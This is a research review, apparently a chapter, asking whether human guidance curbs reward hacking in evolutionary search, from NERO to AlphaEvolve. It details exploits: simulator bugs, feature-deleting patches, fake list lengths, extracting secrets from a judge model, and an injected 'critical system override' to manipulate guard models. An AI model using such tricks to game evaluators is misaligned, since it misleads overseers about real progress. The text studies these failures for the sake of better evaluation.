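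Yong and colleagues take the third phase as evidence that the advice had become part of the networks, like any behaviour that evolution finds by itself. Miikkulainen and colleagues retell the experiment and add that going round a wall isn't very hard, so the robots without advice had already learned it during the first two phases. Equal performance would also result if selection had by then removed most of the advice, and the success counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

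### When the advantage wears off

Miikkulainen and colleagues also used rules to create an entire starting population. The robots each had ten seconds to get close to an enemy that circled them. Fourteen rules described how to do this, such as by turning left if the enemy was ahead on the left. The rules could also depend on what the robot had just been doing, so a robot that was already turning right and sensed the enemy behind it would keep turning right. One population began with 100 copies of the network made from these rules and another with 100 random networks. The researchers evaluated 3,500 networks from each and repeated the comparison ten times.

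The population with rules succeeded from the start, apart from a slight early dip as evolution introduced variations. After about 1,100 evaluations, the difference between it and the random population was no longer statistically significant. By 1,500 evaluations, which took about three minutes, the random population was doing just as well.

The researchers conclude that the skills in the rules persist as evolution continues. They did persist, but fitness was the distance to the enemy, so the score rewarded the same behavior that the rules prescribed. The wall experiment tests persistence better because the score conflicted with the rule, and the robots stopped following the rule.

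KBANN networks that learn from labelled examples show a similar pattern. In *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1992) reports that networks built from imperfect rules outperformed ordinary networks when training data was scarce, but that ordinary networks caught up wherever researchers could collect enough data. He suggests treating the rules as equivalent to a certain number of examples.

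Shavlik also describes tests in which Towell deliberately damaged the rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did no serious harm until the rules had grown by about half, whereas removing more than a quarter of the conditions made the network worse than one built without rules. Training was better at discarding irrelevant conditions than at supplying missing ones. This is a problem for using advice against reward hacking, because a designer who doesn't know about an exploit will leave out the condition that excludes it.

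### Advice and the score of an exploit

When advice doesn't help the score, evolution selects against it or, as Karpov and colleagues note, reuses it for something else. The population's reversal of the player's rule was welcome because the flag was on the left. But a population would also reverse a rule such as "stay on the ground" if climbing earned a better score.

Researchers usually count this flexibility as a strength. In *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006) pass knowledge from one task to another as advice. They want helpful knowledge to speed up learning and unhelpful knowledge not to slow it down. That is a sensible aim if the reward is right. But if the reward has a loophole, advice to avoid it is unhelpful by the learner's only standard, the reward itself. So the better a method is at recovering from bad advice, the less it can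 be relied on to follow good advice that lowers the reward.

NERO itself had a loophole of this kind. Players put up walls so that their robots would learn to go round them. Lehman and colleagues recount that, during the game's development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine that simulated the game's physics. After the team fixed the bug, the robots went back to walking round the walls.

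The only slider used in the advice experiment rewarded going to the flag, regardless of how a robot got past the wall. If the bug had still been there, a robot that wiggled over the wall in time would have scored as much as one that walked round it, and more if climbing got it closer to the flag before its 5.5 seconds ran out. Advice to go round the right-hand side makes that route easier to find but doesn't change either score, whereas fixing the bug makes climbing impossible.

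Finding the intended solution sooner could still reduce reward hacking if the designer then stops the search. Suppose each generation has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the first wall-climber. A search of 600 generations has a 45 percent chance of producing one. If good advice lets the designer stop after 100, the chance drops to 10 percent. Stopping early helps when exploits are rare and the designer can tell that the task is done. It would help little against the wall-climbing, which evolved consistently. Yong and colleagues ran all three versions for the same number of generations, so their experiment could not have shown this benefit even if they had counted exploits.

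Advice could also make an exploit easier to find. A rule that keeps robots moving along a wall gives them more contact with it, and the wiggle presumably began with such contact. Nobody has measured whether advice makes exploits easier or harder to find on balance.

### Checking the advice or making it binding

An advantage of advice over most human input is that it starts out readable. *Interactive Neuroevolution* points out that people may therefore be able to interpret what evolution later does to it, as Yong and colleagues did when they found the reversed turn. Software can help with this. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) turned trained KBANN networks back into rules that were nearly as accurate as the networks on two molecular biology problems. Their method assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged,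 and it can miss the combined effect of many weak connections. Both limitations matter for evolved networks, because NEAT keeps adding structure and can put an old unit to a new use. If a robot had full-confidence advice, someone who read only the advice part of its network would find the right-hand rule intact even though the robot went left.

A designer who wants the rule always to be followed has to enforce it somewhere that evolution can't change. Shavlik recommends pulling the weights of a KBANN network back towards their initial values during training, which helps to preserve the original rules. But this only limits changes to the weights, and the network's behaviour can still change. Checking what each robot does and disqualifying any that break the rule would be more reliable, as would having the game override forbidden moves.

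Either measure would turn the advice into a constraint, with the usual drawback that a wrong rule excludes good solutions. If the game had forced every robot to go round the right-hand side, none could have reached the flag in time once it moved to the left.

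## Studies with human participants and human-designed starting populations

Most experiments with advice or demonstrations test one method at a time, and the researchers often provide the guidance themselves. Bryant, for instance, recorded his own games of Legion II. In 2011, Karpov and colleagues recruited 16 students and compared advice, examples and shaping on the same tasks. Other researchers have asked people for complete solutions and added these to the starting population. In theory, these solutions give no lasting protection against reward hacking, because later generations can abandon them, but the experiments show how much of the human contribution survives in practice.

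### Comparing advice, examples and shaping

The 16 participants were first-year students on a research course at the University of Texas at Austin. They worked in OpenNERO, a research platform that includes NERO, and trained simulated robots for three tasks:

- **Avoiding an obstacle.** The robot has to reach a target behind a wall.
- **Chasing.** The robot has to catch a target that moves in a circle.
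- **Gathering resources.** The robot has to collect four targets from behind two walls, with little time to spare.

A robot earned 1 point for each target it reached and a fraction of 0.1 for getting close to one.

Each student was to try every task in two ways. One was scripting, or writing a full set of if-then rules that controlled the robot without any evolution. The other was advice, examples or shaping. Students who gave advice wrote it in the scripting language, and the program spliced their rules into the evolving networks. Students who used shaping could add, remove, resize and move walls and targets while evolution ran. Students had at most 30 minutes per attempt and 150 minutes in total, so some didn't get through all six attempts. For comparison, Karpov and colleagues ran evolution without any help 30 times on each task.

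| Task | Most successful method | Attempts with advice | With examples | With shaping | With scripting | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an obstacle | Examples | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 29 |
| Chasing | Advice | 3 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 31 |
| Gathering resources | Shaping | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 28 |
| All three tasks | – | 9 | 17 | 18 | 44 | 88 |

For example, a student drove a robot through the task with the keyboard while the program recorded the robot's position at every step. The program then cut the path into ten-step segments. To evaluate a network, it put the robot at the start of the first segment and let the network drive for ten steps. If the robot stayed close to the recorded path, the program went on to the next segment. If the robot strayed too far, the program worked out which speeds and turns would have produced the recorded path and trained the network on them with one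 pass of backpropagation through the ten steps. It then wrote the changed weights back into the network's genes, as Bryant's program did. The network's score was the fraction of segments it followed, so a network that followed four of the six segments in a 60-step path would score 0.67.

The paper describes this score in one place as the network's fitness, and in another as one of several ways to earn up to 0.1 points, alongside the full point for reaching a target. The difference would matter a great deal for reward hacking. If following the path is worth at most 0.1, a robot that reaches the target by any route, including through a simulator bug, outscores one that follows the student's path faithfully and stops just short, whereas a shortcut earns nothing if following the path is the whole fitness.

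### Why a different method won each time

Karpov and colleagues measured the average time per solution, or the total time students spent on a method, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. Unassisted evolution beat scripting on all three tasks. On each task, one form of guidance beat unassisted evolution, but advice and shaping both did worse than unassisted evolution at getting round the obstacle.

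Examples suit the obstacle task because the right behaviour is one specific path, which is quick to drive. All the students who gave examples solved the task, and sooner than evolution did alone.

Chasing is harder to demonstrate, and the students' first examples didn't help much. Shaping failed completely. The obvious easier versions of the task use a target that is slower or moves in a smaller circle, and catching it takes very different behaviour from catching the real one, so practice on them doesn't carry over. But a rule for chasing is fairly easy to state, and every student who gave advice succeeded.

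None of the reported scripts caught the moving target, even though students wrote them in the same language as the advice. Karpov and colleagues explain that evolution can correct mistakes in the rules and learn part of the task by itself. The rules people wrote were apparently roughly right, and evolution made them more precise.

Gathering resources breaks down naturally into stages. A student could remove every target except the one the robot should collect first, run evolution until the robot collects it reliably, and then put the next one back. Advice and examples have to cover the whole sequence at once.

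The guided searches outperformed unassisted evolution when compared by clock time, even though they tested fewer networks. Unassisted evolution always ran at full speed, without displaying the robots. The students spent part of their time driving, writing or thinking, and sometimes slowed the search by a factor of four or five to watch it. Human guidance should therefore be even more valuable when each test takes longer, as it does with a physical robot.

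### How far to trust the comparison

The samples are very small, especially for advice. Karpov and colleagues write that advice let all the students solve the chase, but that was three people at most. They excluded each student's first attempt from the results because students improved once they were used to the interface. The 88 attempts in the table must include those first attempts, since 16 students with six attempts each could have made only 80 others. The results are therefore based on about 72 attempts, and the researchers report no significance tests. Their explanations for why each method suited its task are plausible, but they offered them after seeing which method did best.

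The students also knew more about neuroevolution than typical users would, since they had all used it in a game before and attended a lecture on how it works. Someone without that background might struggle to judge which rule or which easier version of a task would help. Even these students were poor judges of what worked. In a survey afterwards they rated examples highest and advice lowest, and Karpov and colleagues suspect that the ratings partly reflect how much fun each method was.

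The study did not measure reward hacking. A student succeeded if the robot reached the targets, which the fitness function also rewarded. If a robot had wiggled over the wall, as the robots did during NERO's development, the run would have been logged as a success, possibly with a short completion time.

*Interactive Neuroevolution* describes a proposal Karpov's group made a year later for a program that would monitor its own progress and prompt the user for whichever kind of help seemed most useful. If evolution had stagnated, it might suggest shaping the task. This would use people's time well in cases of deception, where the score stops rising. But a search that has just discovered an exploit usually appears to be making excellent progress, so a program that waited for stagnation would not prompt the user when they most needed to look.

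### Seeding with robots that students designed

When people seed an evolutionary search with their own designs, they do their work before the search starts instead of guiding it while it runs. In *EvoRobogami*, Huang, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked 13 students with some robot design experience to build simulated walking robots, then put the designs into the starting population of an evolutionary search.

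A robot had two to six legs, each with two or three links. The students chose the shapes and sizes of the body and legs, and the program worked out the gait from the design. Each robot then had 30 simulated seconds to walk forward. Its fitness was

f = Δx − 0.5·|Δy|,

where Δx is the distance forward and Δy the distance it drifted sideways. The researchers used three terrains: flat ground, a surface with regular bumps, and a valley with one vertical wall and one wall sloping at 45 degrees. They expected the valley to defeat people's intuition, because it isn't symmetrical. Each student could revise a design ten times per terrain, and saw the robot walk and its score after each revision. After removing duplicates, Huang and colleagues had between 125 and 130 designs for each terrain.

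Each starting population contained 30 robots, of which 0, 5, 15, 25 or 30 were human designs and the rest were random. The search used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, with a grid of 400 cells arranged by body length and by how much the legs differed in length. Huang and colleagues ran every mixture ten times on every terrain, with 2,000 rounds of 30 new robots per run.

| Terrain | Best human design | Best evolved robot, random start | Best evolved robot, 25 human designs | Average over the grid, random start | Average over the grid, 25 human designs |
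|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 11.96 | 12.19 | 17.29 | 6.50 | 8.09 |
| Bumps | 9.20 | 10.68 | 13.89 | 5.79 | 6.25 |
| Valley | 3.14 | 13.45 | 10.84 | 6.52 | 5.83 |

The human designs helped a lot on flat ground and bumps. On flat ground, the best robot from a random start barely beat the best student's after 60,000 evaluations, while a start with 25 human designs led to a much better one. The search with 25 human designs also took an average of 1,480 rounds to produce top robots as good as the random start's after 2,000.

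In the valley, including human designs in the starting population made the search's results worse. The students' scores stayed low even after repeated revisions, and their designs lay outside the part of the grid where the search later found good ones. The random starting population produced the best single robot of any mixture and a higher average than nearly all of them. Huang and colleagues conclude at one point that human designs are beneficial in all cases, but their results for the valley contradict this.

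More human designs were not always better. On flat ground, a starting population of only human designs gave a significantly lower average than one with 25, although its best single robot was, if anything, better. On bumps, adding the last five human designs made no difference to the average. *Seeding the Initial Population of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014) mentions a similar result from earlier work on two classic planning problems, finding the shortest round trip and scheduling jobs on machines. Seeding with known good solutions improved the results for the round trip but not for the scheduling, and filling the whole population with them did not necessarily work for either. Random candidates add variety to the population, and people's designs tend to resemble one another.

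The comparison slightly exaggerates the value of human intuition, because the seeds were the students' highest-scoring designs. The students had tested well over a hundred robots per terrain, whereas nobody screened the random ones. A fairer control would have tested as many random robots and kept the best. Those probably would not have matched the best human design on flat ground, which scored nearly 12, while the best of 30 random robots scored about 3. Seeds can also come from a program. *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes an experiment in which paid workers bred pictures on Picbreeder. Their results were more complex, and more appealing to human judges, when they started from pictures that a program had already evolved than when they started from random ones.

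Choosing seeds by score also makes them less useful against reward hacking. If one student had happened on a flaw in the simulator, selecting the top five of 125 designs could have raised the exploit's share from 1 in 125 to 1 in 5. A designer who wants the seeds to represent acceptable walking would do better to choose them by watching the robots walk. Huang and colleagues do not report whether any robot, human-made or evolved, moved forward by falling or sliding. The best evolved robot on flat ground scored 45 percent more than any student's, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether it walked better or covered ground in a way that nobody would call walking.

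### Seeding with policies from expert teams

A student's robot is a list of dimensions that a search can easily mix with others. Experts' solutions to a harder problem may be rule books, statistical models and neural networks, which have no parts in common to recombine. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, get round this with a method called RHEA, short for Realizing Human Expertise through AI. They tested it on the results of the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a competition in 2020 and 2021 to design policies against COVID-19. RHEA has four steps:

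1. **Define.** The organizers fix what a policy receives and returns. In the competition, a policy set the strictness of 12 measures, such as school closures and mask rules, for each day of a 90-day period in a given region. It had two aims, to keep predicted cases low and to keep the total strictness of the measures low.
2. **Gather.** Experts submit policies in whatever form they like. The competition attracted 102 teams from 23 countries, who submitted 169 policies.
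3. **Distill.** The program trains a neural network to imitate each policy, using 212,400 examples of what the policy prescribed. All the policies then have the same form.
4. **Evolve.** The 169 networks go into a starting population of 200, together with 31 random ones, and evolution recombines and mutates them for 100 generations.

A small artificial problem in the same paper shows what recombination can add. One expert recommends measures 1 and 2 in a certain situation, which is worth 1 point. Another recommends measures 3, 4 and 5 in a different situation, also worth 1 point. In the first situation, all five measures together are worth 2 points, and adding a sixth that neither expert proposed raises this to 3. In the second, all six are worth 4 points, but measure 5 is redundant, and dropping it raises the total to 5 points. Nearly every other combination is worth nothing, so evolution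 from a random start has little to select for. Even with only ten possible measures, it did not reliably find all the best trade-offs. Starting from the experts' policies, it found them every time.

For the pandemic policies, Meyerson and colleagues compared Pareto fronts. A policy is on the front if no other policy is at least as good on both aims and better on one. Over ten runs, RHEA improved on about 75 percent of the policies on the distilled networks' front, while evolution from a random start improved on far fewer. The researchers also estimated which policy a government would choose if it wanted the fewest predicted cases within a fixed limit on strictness. Under the limits that governments seemed to accept at the time, almost 100 percent of the chosen policies came from RHEA.

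All these figures come from a predictor, a model that estimates how many cases would follow from a policy. It determined fitness during evolution and also scored the final policies, so the experiment had no second measure that could have exposed an exploit. The evolved policies also went beyond anything the experts had submitted, using fewer kinds of measure, changing them more often and following stronger weekly patterns. A model trained on what governments have done is least reliable for schedules that hardly any government has tried, and a search that selects for low predictions will favour schedules whose predictions are too low. The evolved policies may still contain good ideas, and Portugal and France did use weekly patterns for a while. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's errors can compound, and suggest adding estimates of its uncertainty and having people check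 for glaring mistakes.

Distillation had also changed the human policies somewhat before evolution began. When Meyerson and colleagues ranked the original policies and their distilled copies by predicted cases and by strictness, the two sets of rankings correlated at about 0.7. They consider this a success, since many policies scored so similarly that a small difference could change their order. But the copies were trained on their average error in imitating the prescriptions, so a copy could have lost a rare precaution that an expert had built in with little effect on that average. The researchers suggest that in future experts could specify which behaviours a copy must preserve.

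### Two seeds and a missing objective

Young, Francon and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, used the same method with far fewer seeds. Their policies decide how to change land use in each cell of a world map. They aim both to reduce carbon emissions, as estimated by a predictor, and to change as little land as possible. Two of the 100 networks in the starting population imitated simple human ideas, one to change nothing and the other to turn as much land as possible into forest.

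Two seeds made a large difference. Without them, evolution missed the half of the Pareto front with small changes in land use, which are the most realistic, even when Young and colleagues combined the results of ten runs. Adding 19 more seeds, which imitated a good hand-written rule at different settings, brought no significant further improvement. The seeds apparently helped more by marking the two ends of the range than by being good policies.

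The evolved policies beat the hand-written rule overall. Young and colleagues compared one of them with the rule when each changed just under 20 percent of the land on average. The evolved policy absorbed about 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the rule about 14. Surprisingly, when they compared the two cell by cell, the evolved policy was better on both aims in only 1 of 24,204 cases. The rule never changed more than 35 percent of a cell, whereas the evolved policy made very large changes in a few places where they absorbed the most carbon. Young and colleagues present this as an insight, and it is one for a global planner, but a farmer whose whole district became forest might call it a loophole, since the score averages over all the cells and doesn't limit the change in any one of them.

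The treatment of cropland is closer to reward hacking. Forest absorbs more carbon than crops do, and neither aim included food production, so converting cropland improved the score, and the evolved policies removed more of it than the hand-written rule did. Young and colleagues recognized that this could cause food shortages, so they added a third aim, to change the amount of cropland as little as possible, and a seed that created forest without using cropland. Some of the resulting policies beat the hand-written rule on all three aims. The researchers made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects, but only the new aim altered which policies scored well.

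### What remains of the human designs

None of the student-designed robots in Huang and colleagues' starting populations remained in the final populations. Evolved robots had replaced them, often building on their dimensions. The human designs still had a lasting effect on fitness, raising it on flat ground and lowering it in the valley.

Meyerson and colleagues traced each final policy back through its parents to the starting population. Some policies came from a single cross between two distilled networks, others from a long series of crosses. The experts' shares of this ancestry were very consistent from run to run. A few teams whose own policies performed poorly contributed a great deal, which is a good reason to collect a wide range of solutions.

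Ancestry is a weak guide to behaviour, however. Each parent counts for half of a child's ancestry, no matter how much mutation has changed the child's weights. The experts' networks also made up 169 of the 200 in the starting population, so human ancestry would average about 85 percent even without selection for fitness. The land-use figures are more informative because each seed was only 1 percent of its population. The network that changed nothing was an ancestor of 94 percent of the policies on the final front and accounted for over 30 percent of their ancestry on average, so selection clearly favoured its descendants. Yet many of them converted a lot of cropland, while the original network converted none.

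The results on the valley terrain are some evidence that seeds can restrain a search for a while. After 60,000 evaluations, the populations that started with 25 human designs still hadn't found robots as good as those from the random start. If the higher-scoring robots had been exploits, the human designs would have delayed their discovery. But the delay came from people's poor intuition about the valley, so it would hold back a good solution as readily as an exploit. The restraint was also only partial, since the best robots from the seeded populations scored more than three times as much as the best student's robot.

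In software repair, evolutionary search can exploit the score even when nearly all of the human seed survives. GenProg starts from the faulty program, which people wrote. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two related systems. Most gave wrong outputs on the tests and had been accepted only because of errors in the experiments. The overwhelming majority of the accepted repairs were incorrect, and amounted to a single change that deleted some of what the program was supposed to do. Deleting a feature can stop a test from failing if no other test checks that the feature works. Qi and colleagues did not compare these repairs with programs evolved from scratch, so their analysis doesn't show whether starting from human code made such exploits rarer.

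## Observations of language-model-driven evolution guided by experts

GenProg changes programs at random. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the changes, so people can advise the search in plain language rather than in the formal rules that NERO required. Mathematicians have used the system on a large scale and describe what their advice achieved and how the search exploited their scores. Very few of these accounts include a comparison run without the advice.

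### How AlphaEvolve works and where advice enters

The user supplies three things, as Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, explain: a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program, and an evaluator that the system cannot modify. The starting program can be crude, and comments in it mark the parts that the model may rewrite. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the paper that introduced the system, describe the loop:

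1. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores, instructions for proposing changes, and whatever the user has written. This can include equations, research papers and suggestions.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to replace and its replacement.
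4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program with its score. Programs that score well are more likely to become parents.

Advice enters at step 2, so it influences variation. It has no effect at step 4, where two programs that produce the same result get the same score whether or not they follow the advice. Mutation can't gradually remove the advice the way it did in NERO, because the user's text goes into the prompts throughout the run. But selection can still favour programs that depart from it.

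As an exception, a person's words can affect evaluation or selection directly when they describe qualities that are hard to express in an evaluator, such as the simplicity of code. Novikov and colleagues explain that a separate language model can grade programs for such qualities, and that the system can add the grades to the scores or discard programs that fail. However, the grading model is a learned judge, and evolutionary search has exploited flaws in learned judges before.

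Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. In this mode, the evolved program searches for a mathematical object instead of describing one. It has a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One reply from the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects. The evolved programs also search for high scores, but without taking the prompt as input, so reward hacking can occur through a loophole even if the language model did not propose it.

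### What expert advice achieved

Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and their co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, leaving 8 where it fell short.

Georgiev and colleagues write that results nearly always improved significantly when an expert put a useful insight into the prompt, and that subject experts always did much better with AlphaEvolve than other users. They offer this as a lesson from experience and give no count. However, Tao (2025), in the blog post *math discovery at scale*, reports that AlphaEvolve struggled with problems in analytic number theory even with suitable expert hints, though he adds that the prompts may have been at fault.

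One success was on the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but many months of searching had not produced one. Georgiev and colleagues advised AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably close to having a four-fold symmetry, that the axes might not meet exactly in the middle of the grid, and that most points probably lay near the edge. After a few days it found a set of 112. The advice may well have made this possible, but Georgiev and colleagues do not describe a run without it.

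They did make such a comparison for Nikodym sets. Take a number system with q elements (a finite field), so that its plane has q² points. A Nikodym set is a set of points in this plane such that every point of the plane, inside the set or not, lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The whole plane qualifies, and the challenge is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set with

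q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q)

points, where O(q log q) stands for an amount no larger than some constant times q log q.

Georgiev and colleagues first ran AlphaEvolve without a hint, and it found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). They then reran the experiment with the hint that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets of size q² − c·q^(3/2), with c a small positive constant, and eventually found several different constructions of the size in the hint.

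For example, when q = 101² = 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points. If we ignore the hidden constants, the search without a hint omitted about q ln q points, or 94,000. The search with the hint omitted about q^(3/2), or 1,030,000, which is about eleven times as many. This ratio is √q / ln q, which grows with q.

The hint gave a target but no method. Georgiev and colleagues find its effect curious and don't explain it. The target may have helped the language model recall a published construction. Tao notes that the model often produced the answer almost immediately when a problem was well known enough to be in its training data. The target may also have led the model to stop refining an approach that could never reach it. The comparison was made only once, on a search that depends on chance, but the gap is so wide that luck alone seems an unlikely explanation.

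This is good evidence that advice can improve a search, but it isn't evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers wanted a smaller Nikodym set and did not report how many programs in either run contained attempts to cheat.

The general claim that advice gives better results also leaves open whether advice reduces hacks. Mathematicians check constructions before publishing and discard the ones that cheat, so the published results leave the hacks out. Suppose 100 runs without advice produced 10 genuine improvements and 20 hacks, and 100 runs with advice produced 30 genuine improvements. The researchers could truthfully write that advice tripled their successes whether the hacks had doubled to 40 or fallen to 5. An expert is also likely to write a better evaluator than a novice, so even if experts do get fewer hacks, their advice may not be the reason.

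### When the prompt and the score differ

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. They told AlphaEvolve in the prompt to find a construction that works for every n, but they scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36.

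AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling when n is a perfect square. Georgiev and colleagues then tested one of its programs on all values of n, and for other values its tilings were sometimes optimal but often not. They point out that the search was rewarded only for perfect squares. They had chosen this score deliberately, so the search was not exploiting an oversight. Still, one would expect this result if a score influences the search more than an instruction in the prompt does. The general problem may also be harder, and they suggest scoring a search on every n as a next experiment.

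### Leaky verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Tao describes the system as "extremely good" at finding such exploits.

In one case, researchers wanted a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by putting many corners in almost the same place, so that the evaluator could not tell the distances apart. The researchers then rescaled every polygon to the same overall width and divided its error by the square of its shortest side. With a width of 1, a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million, so bunching the corners together no longer helps. After that, the search found polygons that met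 the condition with three equidistant corners, but none with four.

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. If an evaluator checks the sofa's position only at certain moments, the sofa can cut through the wall between checks. The researchers counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of the best possible sofa. In a three-dimensional version of the problem, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, whereas the researchers estimated the two earlier candidates at 1.74 and 1.77.

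Neither remedy relied on a prompt asking the system not to cheat, and a third case shows why such a request might not be enough. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had access to the answer. The researchers had instructed this model never to reveal the function, but the evolved programs found phrasings that made it repeat the function, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could do this. The researchers solved the problem in code, by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". This restriction worked whether or not the model followed its instructions.

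An evaluator can also encourage cheating by giving an honest solution too low a score. Georgiev and colleagues made up a logic puzzle with three guards, who lie or tell the truth according to different rules, and three doors, one of which hides a $110 prize. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that guarantee the prize if the guards follow their rules. But cheap language models played the guards and often misunderstood the convoluted questions, so the perfect strategy earned only $83 on average.

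Simpler wordings then raised the average to $94. Later versions used manipulation. The final one announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110 every time. The search had solved the puzzle much earlier and then abandoned the solution, but someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it had just solved it.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

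Bäuerle and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built an interface for AlphaEvolve and gave 11 outside mathematicians access to it for three months. The mathematicians chose their own problems and created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to one another and to the development team, and logged their experiments.

The interface uses human knowledge before a run begins. An assistant turns the user's description into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, which the user can test on a small scale. A critique agent, a language model whose prompt lists patterns that have led to reward hacking, then looks for flaws in the setup. The hints about Nikodym sets guided what the search looked for, whereas the critique agent's advice helps the user fix the score before optimization begins.

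According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the agent was effective at catching common hacks before a run, but hacks remained a frequent failure during runs. One mathematician said that often, when they thought an experiment was doing well, "it was cheating". Another reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. If an evaluator rewards long lists, a list of ten items can then be scored as if it had a thousand. The evaluator's code is unchanged, but it relies on an object that the candidate supplies. A language model trained on human code can write this kind of trick, which random mutation would hardly ever produce.

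The users responded by fixing the setup between runs. Many ran a short exploratory experiment, watched how it developed, and then started a modified version. They rarely read the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. Instead, they followed the score and looked at pictures of the objects the programs built. A picture reveals some hacks, such as a polygon with its corners bunched together, but it may not reveal a list with a false length.

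Some repairs dealt with deception instead. One mathematician wanted to use five hyperplanes (flat slices through a high-dimensional shape) for a task that the search could do only with six. The score was the number of hyperplanes, so it didn't show whether a candidate was getting closer to five. The team suggested giving partial credit to five hyperplanes that almost completed the task. The mathematician warned that in this kind of problem the 99 percent case is very different from the 100 percent case. Partial credit can guide the search, but it can also reward candidates that will never lead to a full solution, so the team proposed a heavy penalty for whatever the hyperplanes missed.

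Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives a first-hand account of such repairs. He is a geometer with early access to AlphaEvolve. For each of three problems, he ran about ten experiments that lasted from a few hours to two days. Between runs he improved the test sets and the scoring, partly to close loopholes, and he found several short runs much more useful for this than one long run.

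One of his safeguards deals with programs that do well only because of how the test happens to label its objects. The evaluator randomly relabels each test case several times and keeps the lowest score. A program that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three versions of the same case gets 0.2 for that case.

Bérczi treats the evaluator as "immutable mathematics" within a run, because changing it changes what the experiment means. This also limits what we can learn about advice from his account and that of Bäuerle and colleagues. If the tenth run has fewer hacks than the first, the cause could be a better prompt, a stricter evaluator, a different test set or a more experienced user, since all of these changed together.

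Uncontrolled observation can still show that something happens, and these accounts establish that reward hacking persists in a widely used system even when experts are advising it and looking for cheats. The people reporting this built the system or had privileged access to it, and had little reason to exaggerate its failures. The accounts also describe how users notice hacks and respond to them.

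But these observations cannot show how much any form of guidance helps. No group of mathematicians worked without the critique agent, and users might have found the remaining hacks common whether it prevented nine in ten or one in ten. It is also unknown how many hacks the users failed to notice. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective.

### Prompts that might prevent exploits

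In theory, advice could make hacks rarer by changing what the language model proposes. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, come closest to saying that it does. They used three similar systems to improve software for tasks such as scheduling jobs and balancing the load between processors. They recommend a prompt with separate parts for the problem, the evaluation criteria and the background, which they say has been crucial in their experience to "preventing evaluator hacking". They do not report hack rates with and without such prompts. They also recommend limiting which edits the model may make, a constraint that, unlike advice, works even if the model doesn't follow the prompt.

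Cheng and colleagues found that hints could help or harm the search. In a task on scheduling database transactions, a hint to process transactions in batches led to worse designs, and the search found a policy that was 30 percent faster without it. In two other tasks, progress under general prompts stopped after 8 to 12 rounds and resumed with more specific hints. They therefore advise starting without hints and adding them when the score stops improving. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, also found human hints especially effective when the search was stuck. Adding hints at that point, like the program Karpov's group proposed that would ask for help when evolution stagnated, is better suited to escaping local optima than to correcting exploits.

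A missing instruction may have contributed to two hacks in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). The task was to decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator never checked that the number of parts a program kept matched the memory budget, and one evolved program exploited this by doing no real work. In a later run, the search changed code it was supposed to leave alone. The project used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, which did not enforce this restriction or mention it in its standard prompt. The researchers discarded the hacked result by hand and reported an earlier program.

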